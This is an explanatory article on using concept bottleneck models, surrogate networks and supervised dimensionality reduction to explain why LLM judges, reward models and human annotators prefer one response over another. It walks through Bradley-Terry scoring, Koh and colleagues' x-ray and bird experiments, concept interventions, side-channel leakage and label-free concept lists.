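# Concept bottleneck models and supervised dimensionality reduction for explaining preference decisions

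## The task: explaining why a predictor prefers one response to another

Developers train new language models and rank existing ones using thousands of comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each comparison records which response was picked but gives no reliable reason. Researchers try to explain these choices using concepts, which are properties of a response that a person can name and check, such as "refuses the request" or "uses bullet points".

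The *predictor* is whatever makes the choice. It may be a group of human annotators, a reward model, or a language-model judge. A reward model is a network that gives each response a single score, and developers train it to score preferred responses higher. A language-model judge is an ordinary language model given both responses in a prompt and asked to choose between them.

Suppose a tenant writes that a landlord has kept the deposit and asks what to do. Reply A explains that the outcome depends on the lease and state law, and describes in general terms how such disputes tend to go. Reply B tells the tenant to photograph the flat, send a demand letter with a two-week deadline and then sue in small claims court. A language-model judge picks A. It may have done so because B gives concrete steps, because A hedges, because A is a little longer, or for some other reason.

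Real LLM judges do differ from people on questions like this. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5.1 judge pairs of replies from two Reddit advice forums, one of them legal. The model agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, well below chance, compared with roughly 70% agreement with human annotators on general-purpose data. The model and the users differed in how they judged replies that focused on clarifying facts or formal processes rather than suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology. The effect of this focus on a reply's chance of winning was about 16 percentage points higher for gpt-5.1 than for the users.

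### From two replies to a probability

A preference dataset is a list of such comparisons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) describes each entry as a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response won. It separates the stages that produce an entry, in which someone writes a prompt, a model (usually) generates the responses, and an annotator labels them. This separation matters for explanation because if every reply to a legal question in the dataset hedges, no number of labels can reveal whether annotators like or dislike hedging in those replies. The paper calls the properties that vary within pairs *measurable preferences*, and the properties that predict the label *expressed preferences*.

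To connect scores with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model. Give reply A a score $s_A$ and reply B a score $s_B$. The probability that A wins is then the logistic function of the gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If response A scores 0.8 higher than response B, the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.69. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 2.3 and 1.5 give the same probability as 12.3 and 11.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how training adjusts the scores to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the response the annotator chose. With a gap of 0.8, this penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B.

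The Bradley-Terry formula is a convention more than a finding about how judges work. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) points out that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, and that other training objectives can achieve this too. An explanation therefore depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption if it uses the exact size of a score gap, but not if it only explains which response ranks higher.

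A network takes numbers as input, so a trained model first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Several of the studies here use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers per text. Subtracting reply B's embedding from reply A's gives the embedding difference, a vector that represents how the replies differ and changes sign when they are swapped. This vector holds much of the information needed to predict the choice, but no single entry corresponds to a concept such as hedging.

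A network trained on preferences passes its input through a series of layers. The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, produces a vector $h$, and a linear head turns it into a score by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up: $s = w \cdot h + b$. In a comparison the constant $b$ cancels:

$$s_A - s_B = w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$$

The two replies affect the network's decision only through this weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, so that layer is a natural place to look for reasons.

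Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest tool for examining a set of vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions reduces a long vector to a few numbers, but those directions may not matter to the choice, and a person may not be able to name them.

### Labels, closed judges and open networks

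"Why did A win?" can be a question about three different objects, and the available evidence differs for each.

The task can be to explain the labels in a dataset. Human annotators have no layers to inspect, and the labels often come from many people with conflicting tastes. An analyst can only look for properties of responses that correlate with being preferred. Movva and colleagues do this for seven datasets and warn that they cannot be sure the properties they find cause people's choices.

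The question can also concern a judge that the analyst can observe only through its answers, such as a commercial model behind an interface. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies showing that the reasons a model gives when asked often sound persuasive without any causal connection to its decision. The usual alternative to asking the judge is to train a surrogate, a second and generally smaller model, to reproduce the judge's choices, and then inspect the surrogate instead.

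Wedgwood and colleagues built a small surrogate, as is typical. For each reply, it takes 6,144 numbers as input, made up of the prompt's embedding, the reply's embedding, their entry-by-entry product and their absolute difference. Two hidden layers of 512 and 128 units reduce these to a penultimate layer of 32 units, and a linear head produces the score. The network scores the two replies separately and is trained to make the difference between the scores match the judge's verdict.

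A surrogate explains the judge only to the extent that it behaves like the judge, and some differences follow from the surrogate's design. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.5 picked the second response 61% of the time, although Wedgwood and colleagues had randomised the order. A network that scores each response separately gives the same preference in either order, so it cannot reproduce this bias, and inspecting its layers will not reveal it. How closely a surrogate matches the judge also depends on the subject matter. Gajcin and colleagues condensed the decisions of a safety judge, Granite Guardian, into readable rules that reproduced between 71% and 98% of those decisions across seven datasets.

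Stated reasons can still be useful if the analyst treats them as noisy data. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask an LLM how the items in many pairs differ, group its answers into shared features, and fit a Bradley-Terry-style model to the grouped answers. The fitted model includes one term for the LLM's preference for a position and another for how readily it mentions each feature, so that neither tendency biases the feature scores.

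The third possible object is a network whose layers the analyst can read. This includes any reward model with public weights, and it needs no stand-in. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, derives a direction for a concept by averaging the differences between hidden vectors for texts that show the concept and texts that do not. An analyst can then measure the angle between this direction and the head's weight vector, or add the direction to the hidden vector and record how the score changes. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuild the reward model so that its score is a weighted sum of a few active features, which a language model names afterwards.

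Open-weight judges allow the same access, but access does not settle what drove a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 of them on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the superficially better answer is the worse one. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations agreed 84.6% of the time, and still 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. So the judges contained information about the better answer that their verdicts did not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, that editing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the property in reaching its verdict. They claim to have shown the first two but not the third. Finding "hedges"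 in the judge's activations in the deposit case would likewise show only that the property can be decoded.

### Two routes to named concepts

One approach is to build the concepts into the model from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept bottleneck model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ scores the input on a fixed list of concepts and $f$ computes the prediction from those scores alone. One of its examples is grading arthritis from knee x-rays using concepts such as "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing". Training requires labels for every concept and for the final target, and the paper compares several ways of training on both.

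Applied to the deposit question, the final step might look like this, with invented numbers and with length on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Concept | Reply A | Reply B | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives concrete steps | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | +0.28 |
| hedges | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.48 |
| length | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.04 |

The contributions add up to a gap of 0.80, which gives a probability of 0.69 that A wins. More than half of the gap comes from hedging. We can also change a concept score and recompute the prediction, which is called an intervention. Lowering A's hedging score to 0.1 shrinks the gap to 0.32 and the probability to 0.58. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reward model with ten concepts and weights that vary with the prompt. Its concept labels are relative, recording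 which of two responses is more coherent, for example.

The word "alone" in the definition matters because a model that also receives text embeddings can bypass the named features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy explained below, of 0.84 for a reward model that received text embeddings together with response length, refusal indicators, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. Ten language models working from the text alone scored below 0.74, so the named features evidently help. But the embeddings may carry the same information as the refusal indicator, so changing the indicator cannot show how much refusal matters in total.

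The other approach starts without predefined concepts. An analyst trains an ordinary network on the choices, or takes an existing reward model, and then extracts features from a hidden layer with PCA or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each hidden-layer vector from a few features in a larger learned set. The analyst then uses a language model to propose a name for each feature, based on the examples where it is strongest. This approach is useful when the judge may care about something unexpected, because nobody has to guess beforehand what that is.

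Wedgwood and colleagues say that their two methods of this kind follow earlier work on concept bottleneck models, citing Koh and colleagues, and they call their 32-unit penultimate layer the "concept layer". This terminology can mislead, because the judge's choice is the only training target and no unit is ever labelled for hedging or anything else. The layer is a bottleneck in width, but whether any of it corresponds to a concept has to be checked after training. The individual units also have no privileged status, since replacing them with 32 independent mixtures of them and adjusting the head's weights to match would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Training on choices therefore cannot by itself determine which mixture should be named as a concept. Koh and colleagues make a similar distinction between bottlenecks and methods that interpret a network after training. They note that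 the latter fail if the network never learned the concept in question and offer no straightforward way to intervene on it.

### What a good explanation must deliver

An explanation should predict the choices. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that, given one random comparison that A won and one that B won, the model gives A the higher probability in the comparison A won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Human choices are too noisy for a model to reach 1.0, so an explanation should be compared with an opaque model of the same data. Movva and colleagues report an average AUC across their datasets of 0.672 for sparse features extracted from embedding differences, compared with 0.766 for a reward model they trained for the purpose. For language-model judges, Wedgwood and colleagues got 0.81 to 0.84 from the penultimate layer of their surrogate and 0.61 to 0.67 from features extracted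 without it.

Each part of the explanation should also have a name that people can check. The name "gives concrete steps" qualifies if a reader who knows only the name can usually tell which of two replies has more of the feature, and if the reader's answers match the feature's values on pairs that weren't used to choose the name. High predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee such names. In the comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues, the features that predicted best were also the ones that most often lacked a reliable name.

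Changing a part should also change the decision in the way the explanation claims. A property can predict a choice without causing it. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling, which may correlate closely with severe arthritis even though inducing it would not give a patient the disease. A bottleneck model can still use that correlation, and they stress that an intervention changes the concept's value inside the model, not in the world. Similar correlations are common in replies to legal questions, where hedged replies tend to be longer because caveats take up words.

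In the deposit case, the check would be to rewrite reply A without its caveats, keeping its length and advice the same, and have the judge compare the pair again. If the invented weights above described this judge, A's win rate over many such pairs should drop from about 69% to about 58%. If it stayed at 69%, hedging was a proxy for some other feature that influenced the judge, even if the concept scores predicted the original verdicts well.

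## Training a concept bottleneck model

The deposit example used invented concept scores and weights. A real concept bottleneck model has to learn both from data, and how it learns them affects what the scores mean. The original evidence on this comes from experiments Koh and colleagues ran in 2020 on x-rays and bird photographs.

Koh and colleagues credit the idea of predicting through concepts to 2009 work by Kumar and colleagues on recognising faces and by Lampert and colleagues on identifying animals. End-to-end neural networks, which go from input to output without a human-specified step in between, soon became more accurate than these systems. This left the impression that predicting through concepts reduces accuracy, and the 2020 experiments tested whether it still did with modern networks.

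In the formula $f(g(x))$ from the previous section, $g$ is the concept predictor, which outputs $k$ concept scores $\hat c$, and $f$ is the target predictor, which outputs the final prediction $\hat y$. For a preference decision, $x$ would be a prompt with two replies and $y$ the judge's choice. To build such a model from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have exactly $k$ units and add a loss term that trains each unit to predict one labelled concept. The model needs concept labels only during training; afterwards it uses its own predicted concept scores.

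### Three training schemes

Each training example has an input $x^{(i)}$, the true concept values $c^{(i)}$ and the target $y^{(i)}$. Training also needs loss functions, which return larger values for worse predictions. The loss on concept $j$ is $L_{C_j}$, and the loss on the target is $L_Y$.

*Independent* training fits the two halves separately. The target predictor learns from the true concept values, and the concept predictor learns from the inputs:

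$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c^{(i)}_j\big)$$

When the finished model runs, $\hat f$ receives the estimates from $\hat g$, although it saw only true values in training.

*Sequential* training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the target predictor to its estimates:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

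This matters when $\hat g$ makes regular mistakes. If it misses half of all faint bone spurs, for example, a target predictor trained on its estimates can learn that a low spur score is only weak evidence of a healthy knee, but one trained on radiologists' labels cannot learn this and will give a low score too much weight.

*Joint* training fits both halves at once, on a weighted sum of the two kinds of loss:

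$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c^{(i)}_j\big) \Big]$$

In joint training, the target can change the concept scores. If a slightly wrong spur score reduces the arthritis loss by more than it increases the weighted spur loss, training will move the score. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much concept error is acceptable for a given improvement in target prediction. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the target loses its influence over $g$, and the result approaches the sequential model. A good value depends on the task. Koh and colleagues searched for the value that predicted the target best while keeping concept accuracy high on held-out data, and chose 1 for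 the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

### Knees and birds

The x-ray task used 36,369 images of knees from 4,172 patients in a long-running American study of osteoarthritis. The model had to predict the severity of the arthritis, which radiologists grade on a four-level scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, also graded by radiologists, covered bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone at particular places in the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. The concept predictor was a standard image network, and the target predictor was a small three-layer network.

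The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the CUB dataset. The 112 concepts were yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts had provided noisy concept labels, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. The target predictor here was a single linear layer, like the weighted sum in the deposit example.

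They compared the three schemes with a standard network with the same layers but no concept labels. Error on x-rays is the root mean square error on the 0–3 scale, and error on birds is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species. The concept columns use the same two measures, averaged over concepts.

| Training | X-ray error | Bird error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
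| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard model, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy, but joint training recovered most of the loss. A network that predicted concepts as a side task, but did not base its decision on them, had the lowest bird error at 0.162. So the concept labels helped with learning, and the bird model lost accuracy because its decision was restricted to them.

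In the x-ray task, radiologists use these same concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the concept list comes close to defining the target. For preference data, nobody has a similar list of what makes one reply better than another.

Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case that suggests when a bottleneck should help. Take an input of $d$ numbers, $k$ concepts and a target, all related linearly, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the target. With plenty of data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck relative to a standard model satisfies

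$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and concept labels that have a tenth of the target's noise variance, the bound is 0.10. If the concept labels have ten times the target's noise variance, the bound is 0.91 and the advantage nearly disappears. Human preferences are noisy targets, so this analysis favours a bottleneck if annotators can label the concepts much more reliably than they can pick the better reply, and if the concepts cover what matters to the preference.

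The two entries marked "probe" test the other approach, which extracts concepts from a network trained without them. A linear probe predicts a concept as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. Koh and colleagues trained probes on the standard networks and found that they predicted concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did. On x-rays, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. On birds, the probes' F1 score, which penalises both missed attributes and false alarms, was 0.77, compared with 0.92. The bottleneck models had an advantage because they used the concept labels to train the whole network, while the probes could only reweight a finished layer. The result still shows that a network trained on the target alone need not arrange its activations along the concepts a person would choose.

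### Correcting a concept and recomputing the prediction

Someone who knows the true value of a concept can intervene on an x-ray model by replacing that concept's score among the ten predicted scores and running the target predictor again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the dataset's concept labels. They set the order of corrections in advance by correcting each concept alone on held-out data and ranking the concepts by how much this improved the model's predictions.

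Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger improvement than any choice of training scheme produced. A radiologist working with the model might therefore do better than either alone, though Koh and colleagues say that showing this would take a study with real people.

A detail of the dataset probably makes this result look better than it should. Radiologists graded most of the concepts only for participants who showed arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. For those other participants, a "corrected" concept value therefore gives the model some information from the arthritis grade itself.

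The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but best once all ten concepts were set to their true values. Its target predictor was trained on true concept values, so each correction brought the predictor's input closer to its training inputs, whereas in the sequential and joint models each correction moved the input further from them.

Correcting a joint model's concept scores can even make its predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the model's scores with the true concept values slightly raised the error. The scores had drifted from their labels towards whatever helped predict the grade, and the target predictor had adapted to those scores. The joint bird model, also trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, did not become more accurate with corrections either. Anyone who trains jointly therefore has to give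 the model true concept values and check that the error falls.

Corrections were less effective when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer target predictor with a linear one, although accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain why. This result is relevant to explanations of preferences, which often use a linear final step so that people can read the weights.

Editing a concept takes a further step in the sequential and joint bird models, because their target predictor reads logits, the raw scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities. The true value of "has a black wing" is 0 or 1, and no finite logit corresponds exactly to either. Koh and colleagues therefore set the concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values across the training photographs if the attribute was present, or to the 5th percentile if it was absent. For example, if the 95th percentile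 for black wings were 3.0, the edited logit for a bird with black wings would be 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

This rule is rather arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and it should work worst for rare attributes. They kept any attribute present in at least ten of the 200 species. Only about 5% of photographs show an attribute at that limit, so the 95th percentile falls near the boundary between birds that have it and birds that don't. When they rebuilt the joint model so that the target predictor took probabilities as input, which can be set directly to the true value, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

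Koh and colleagues also corrected bird attributes in groups, because a person who names the wing colour settles every wing-colour attribute at once. They corrected only attributes visible in the photograph and took the groups in random order. Correcting several groups raised accuracy substantially in the independent and sequential models, and most in the independent one, but did not improve the joint model that read logits. They call the result optimistic, because it assumes that experts never err and that all birds of a species look alike. The second assumption also affects the measured accuracy, because every correction used the species' majority label and so brought in information about the species that might not have been in the photograph.

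*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested concept corrections, including imperfect ones, in a controlled experiment. The task was to classify drawings of two types of fictional robot, whose body parts determined their type by a known rule. A network trained end to end classified 88% of the robots correctly, and a bottleneck model with the right seven concepts classified 84.5% correctly. Perfectly correcting every uncertain concept raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 92.0%, and the first correction alone raised it to 91.8%.

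With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, correcting one concept gave the bottleneck model an accuracy of 88.6%, while correcting all of them gave 86.0%. Corrections from a language model that was also right about 80% of the time gave 83.6%, which was worse than making no corrections. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Anyone who plans to have a language model check concept scores for replies should therefore measure its accuracy on each concept, especially those the bottleneck model gets wrong.

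### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A network can use a shortcut that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. To test whether concepts protect against this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training images, each species always appeared in one kind of scene, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the same species might appear in a coffee shop.

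The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The standard network relied on the background, which predicted the species very well during training. The background predicted attributes such as a black wing poorly, because many species share each attribute and it therefore appeared against many backgrounds.

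Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and the shift did increase the bottleneck models' error, which had been 20% to 24% on the original photographs. The protection depends on which concepts the model uses and on what changes between training and test. It works only when the shortcut is less strongly linked to the concepts than to the target. The length of written replies may not meet that condition, because hedged replies tend to be longer. A model can therefore learn to score hedging partly by length, and passing the decision through a score called "hedges" doesn't prevent that.

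Concept labels alone don't stop a bird model from using the wrong evidence. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) points out that a throat-colour score can come from a patch of wing if that patch predicts throat colour well enough. The paper's model reads each attribute from its own region of the bird, and learns to find those regions from labelled body-part positions. Labelling positions on under 1% of the training images raised the share of correctly placed regions from near chance to about three-quarters of the share achieved with full labelling. Species accuracy hardly changed over the whole range, so an analyst who checks only accuracy can't tell whether a throat score comes from the throat.

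### Side channels

When the listed concepts leave out something that matters, the obvious fix is to give the target predictor the input as well. This direct path from input to target is called a side channel. The reward model in the previous section that combined text embeddings with a refusal indicator had one. A side channel usually improves accuracy, but it changes what we can learn from intervening on the concepts.

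As with that reward model, editing one concept score doesn't change the information about that concept in the side channel, which is why Koh and colleagues say that nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation. Suppose a bone spur should add 0.6 to a knee's severity score, but the concept predictor misses a clearly visible spur. The side channel receives the same x-ray and has learned to compensate for such misses, so it adds the 0.6 itself and the severity score is right. If a radiologist then corrects the spur concept, that adds another 0.6 and makes the score too high, even though the correction was accurate.

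Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that such damage has no upper limit. Earlier work had proposed two conditions as safeguards. The first is that the side channel should hold all the information about the target that the concepts lack, and the second is that each concept's own contribution should stay in its own score. For any given amount of damage, they construct a case where correcting a concept does more, even though the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. In their experiments, corrections did more damage when the concept list was less complete, which is also when a developer has most reason to add a side channel.

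A model may use the side channel for more than what the concepts miss. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) tested this by replacing the side channel's content with something unrelated to the input and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. When models were trained only for accuracy, their predictions often changed, even on a task of adding two digits shown as images, where the concepts were the digits themselves and the model needed no other information.

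A model may rely on its side channel partly because its target predictor is linear. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express that rule, so the model will compute the combination in the side channel and pass it to the predictor. An analyst who then finds small weights on both concepts would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

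Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training loss whenever predictions with and without the side channel differ. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a linear model predicting whether someone looks young put many of its largest weights on unnamed side-channel units. With the penalty, large weights moved to named concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%. Correcting the concepts also had more effect on the predictions. The drop in accuracy may be larger on other tasks. In the digit task, linear models could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

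Other designs let the concept representations carry extra information instead of adding a separate path for it. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a mixture of two vectors, which can encode more than whether the concept is present. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that on the bird data, such a model improved less than a plain bottleneck when given the true concept values. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced a general foot-shape concept in the list with six specific shapes, while the test robots had ten. Three designs that let extra image information through did not beat the end-to-end network, even with every listed concept corrected. The concept embedding model's vectors contained the missing foot shape, but in a form that the target predictor had not learned to use.

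### What later work kept and changed

Research after 2020 kept the basic structure and continued to use the bird dataset. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept-based models, of which 72 used the bird dataset and only 6 used the x-rays. All three training schemes are also still in use. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) minimises the joint loss with the same weight $\lambda$, *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses independent training for its main experiments on noisy labels, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds on sequential training.

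Researchers have changed how the target predictor receives concepts. Ramachandram feeds probabilities to the final layer, so an edit passes through fixed weights and there is no percentile to choose. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, pass on only a yes or no for each concept. They also tie concepts to example image parts that a person can inspect, because in their view training with concept labels does not guarantee that a score means what its name suggests. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the score of each concept that is present by a fixed amount. It also includes a control that Koh's experiments lacked, raising the same number of scores with the concept labels shuffled to check that any benefit comes from the right concepts.

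The order of corrections has changed too. Where the bird experiments took groups at random, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) corrects the concepts with the most uncertain scores first. (The "preference optimization" in its title is a way of training on faulty concept labels, and the model does not predict preferences.)

The more important revision gives the target predictor true concept values during training. In Koh's sequential and joint models, the predictor received them only after training was over. *TRACE* (2026), a model for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment, randomly gives the predictor either the true value or the model's own score for each basic concept, with a chosen probability. The training loss also penalises disagreement between the prediction from the model's own scores and the prediction from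 this mixed list. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing this step hurt performance the most.

Training on the fully corrected list is a weaker remedy. Verghese and colleagues found that it reduces the damage when someone corrects every concept, but does not reliably prevent damage when someone corrects only a few, as people normally would. They also add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. Combining the two methods made harmful corrections substantially rarer and less damaging without losing accuracy.

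### Choosing between the schemes

Joint training has generally given higher accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained several versions afresh on the bird data. With graded concept scores, the joint model identified 70.8% of birds correctly, compared with 63.9% for the independent model. With scores forced to yes or no, the figures were 65.0% and 64.4%. All four models predicted the concepts with about 95.6% accuracy. Most of the joint model's advantage disappeared with yes-or-no scores, which suggests that it came from extra information in the graded values. A later section covers this extra information, known as leakage.

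The same graded joint model had pronounced dips in accuracy partway through a series of random corrections. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise found that standard bottleneck models can make more errors after several corrections. Joint training suits a developer who mainly wants good predictions and has tested that corrections help. It does not guarantee the accuracy of an unrestricted network. In the 2020 bird experiment, the unrestricted network was only 2.4 percentage points ahead of the joint model, but the one Galliamov and colleagues trained reached 91.9%, a lead of 21 points.

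Sequential training keeps the target from influencing the concept scores but still lets the target predictor adjust to errors in those scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* uses it for this reason. Once the concept predictor is trained, fitting $f$ requires only inputs and targets, so an analyst could label concepts for a few thousand pairs of replies and then fit $f$ on every recorded choice. The same frozen concept predictor can serve several judges, so differences between their fitted weights cannot come from differences in how a concept such as "hedges" is scored. On the bird data, though, sequential training was less accurate than joint training, and correcting its concept scores worked less well than correcting those of the independent model.

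Independent training is the natural choice for examining what would happen if a concept had a different value. Its target predictor learns directly how the labelled concepts relate to the target, and in both of the 2020 experiments it responded best to corrections. Without corrections, it is at a disadvantage because $f$ must use estimated concepts, whose errors were absent from its training data. Like joint training in the form given above, it also needs concept labels for every example used to train $f$, whereas sequential training can fit $f$ to choices without concept labels.

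## Choosing the concepts and labelling them

A concept bottleneck model needs labelled examples of every concept. Labelling 5,000 pairs of replies for 20 concepts takes 100,000 judgments, or twice as many if labellers score each reply separately. Skirzyński and colleagues consider this labelling the main barrier to using these models. They reviewed the ten most used datasets and found noisy concept labels in six and subjective concepts in eight. Only one of the ten, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts, consists of text.

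Experts, such as the radiologists in the x-ray study, are the obvious people to label concepts, but they are also the most expensive. Crowd workers cost less, but their bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. Even simple labels contain many errors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* cites an audit by Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), who found that 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, were mislabelled.

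Training can also make a correct label wrong. Image networks usually learn from randomly cropped photographs, and a crop that cuts off a bird's belly still has the label "white underparts". Shortening a long reply to fit a model's input limit would likewise make the label "hedges" wrong if the caveats come at the end and are cut off.

The cheapest labeller is a language model or, for pictures, a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. Colamonaco and colleagues write that needing concept labels is not a significant limitation in practice because such a model can supply them, but this is true only if the model's labels are accurate.

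### Label-free bottlenecks

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither an expert's list of concepts nor hand labels. It turns an existing image network into a bottleneck model in four steps.

To draft the list, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, such as a bird species, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted concepts that were longer than 30 characters or seemed absent from the training images. They also removed concepts that were too close to a class name or to another concept, measured by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cutoffs were 0.85 for class names and 0.9 for other concepts. Concepts close to class names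 were removed because a concept called "crow" would not explain how the model recognised a crow, just as "more helpful" would not explain a decision in a preference task.

Next, they score every training image on every concept with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space, so a photograph of a crow should lie near the words "black wings". The score of image $x_i$ on concept $t_j$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$.

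The third step adds a layer whose units are weighted sums of the network's own activations. Training makes unit $j$ rise and fall across the images along with the CLIP scores for concept $j$. Let $q_j$ be the unit's values over all images and $P_j$ the CLIP scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

$$\text{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{q_j^3 \cdot P_j^3}{\lVert q_j^3 \rVert \, \lVert P_j^3 \rVert}$$

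where the cubes apply to each entry. Cubing concentrates the comparison on images with extreme scores. A value of 2 is four times as large as a value of 0.5, but its cube is 64 times as large. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped any unit whose similarity was below 0.45 on validation images.

Finally, they fit a linear layer from concepts to classes, with a penalty that leaves 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for people to read. The finished model classified 72.0% of ImageNet images correctly using 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On the birds it reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7%.

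None of these steps compares the CLIP scores with a person's judgment. The 0.45 cut-off applies to agreement with CLIP, so a unit can pass by reproducing CLIP's mistakes.

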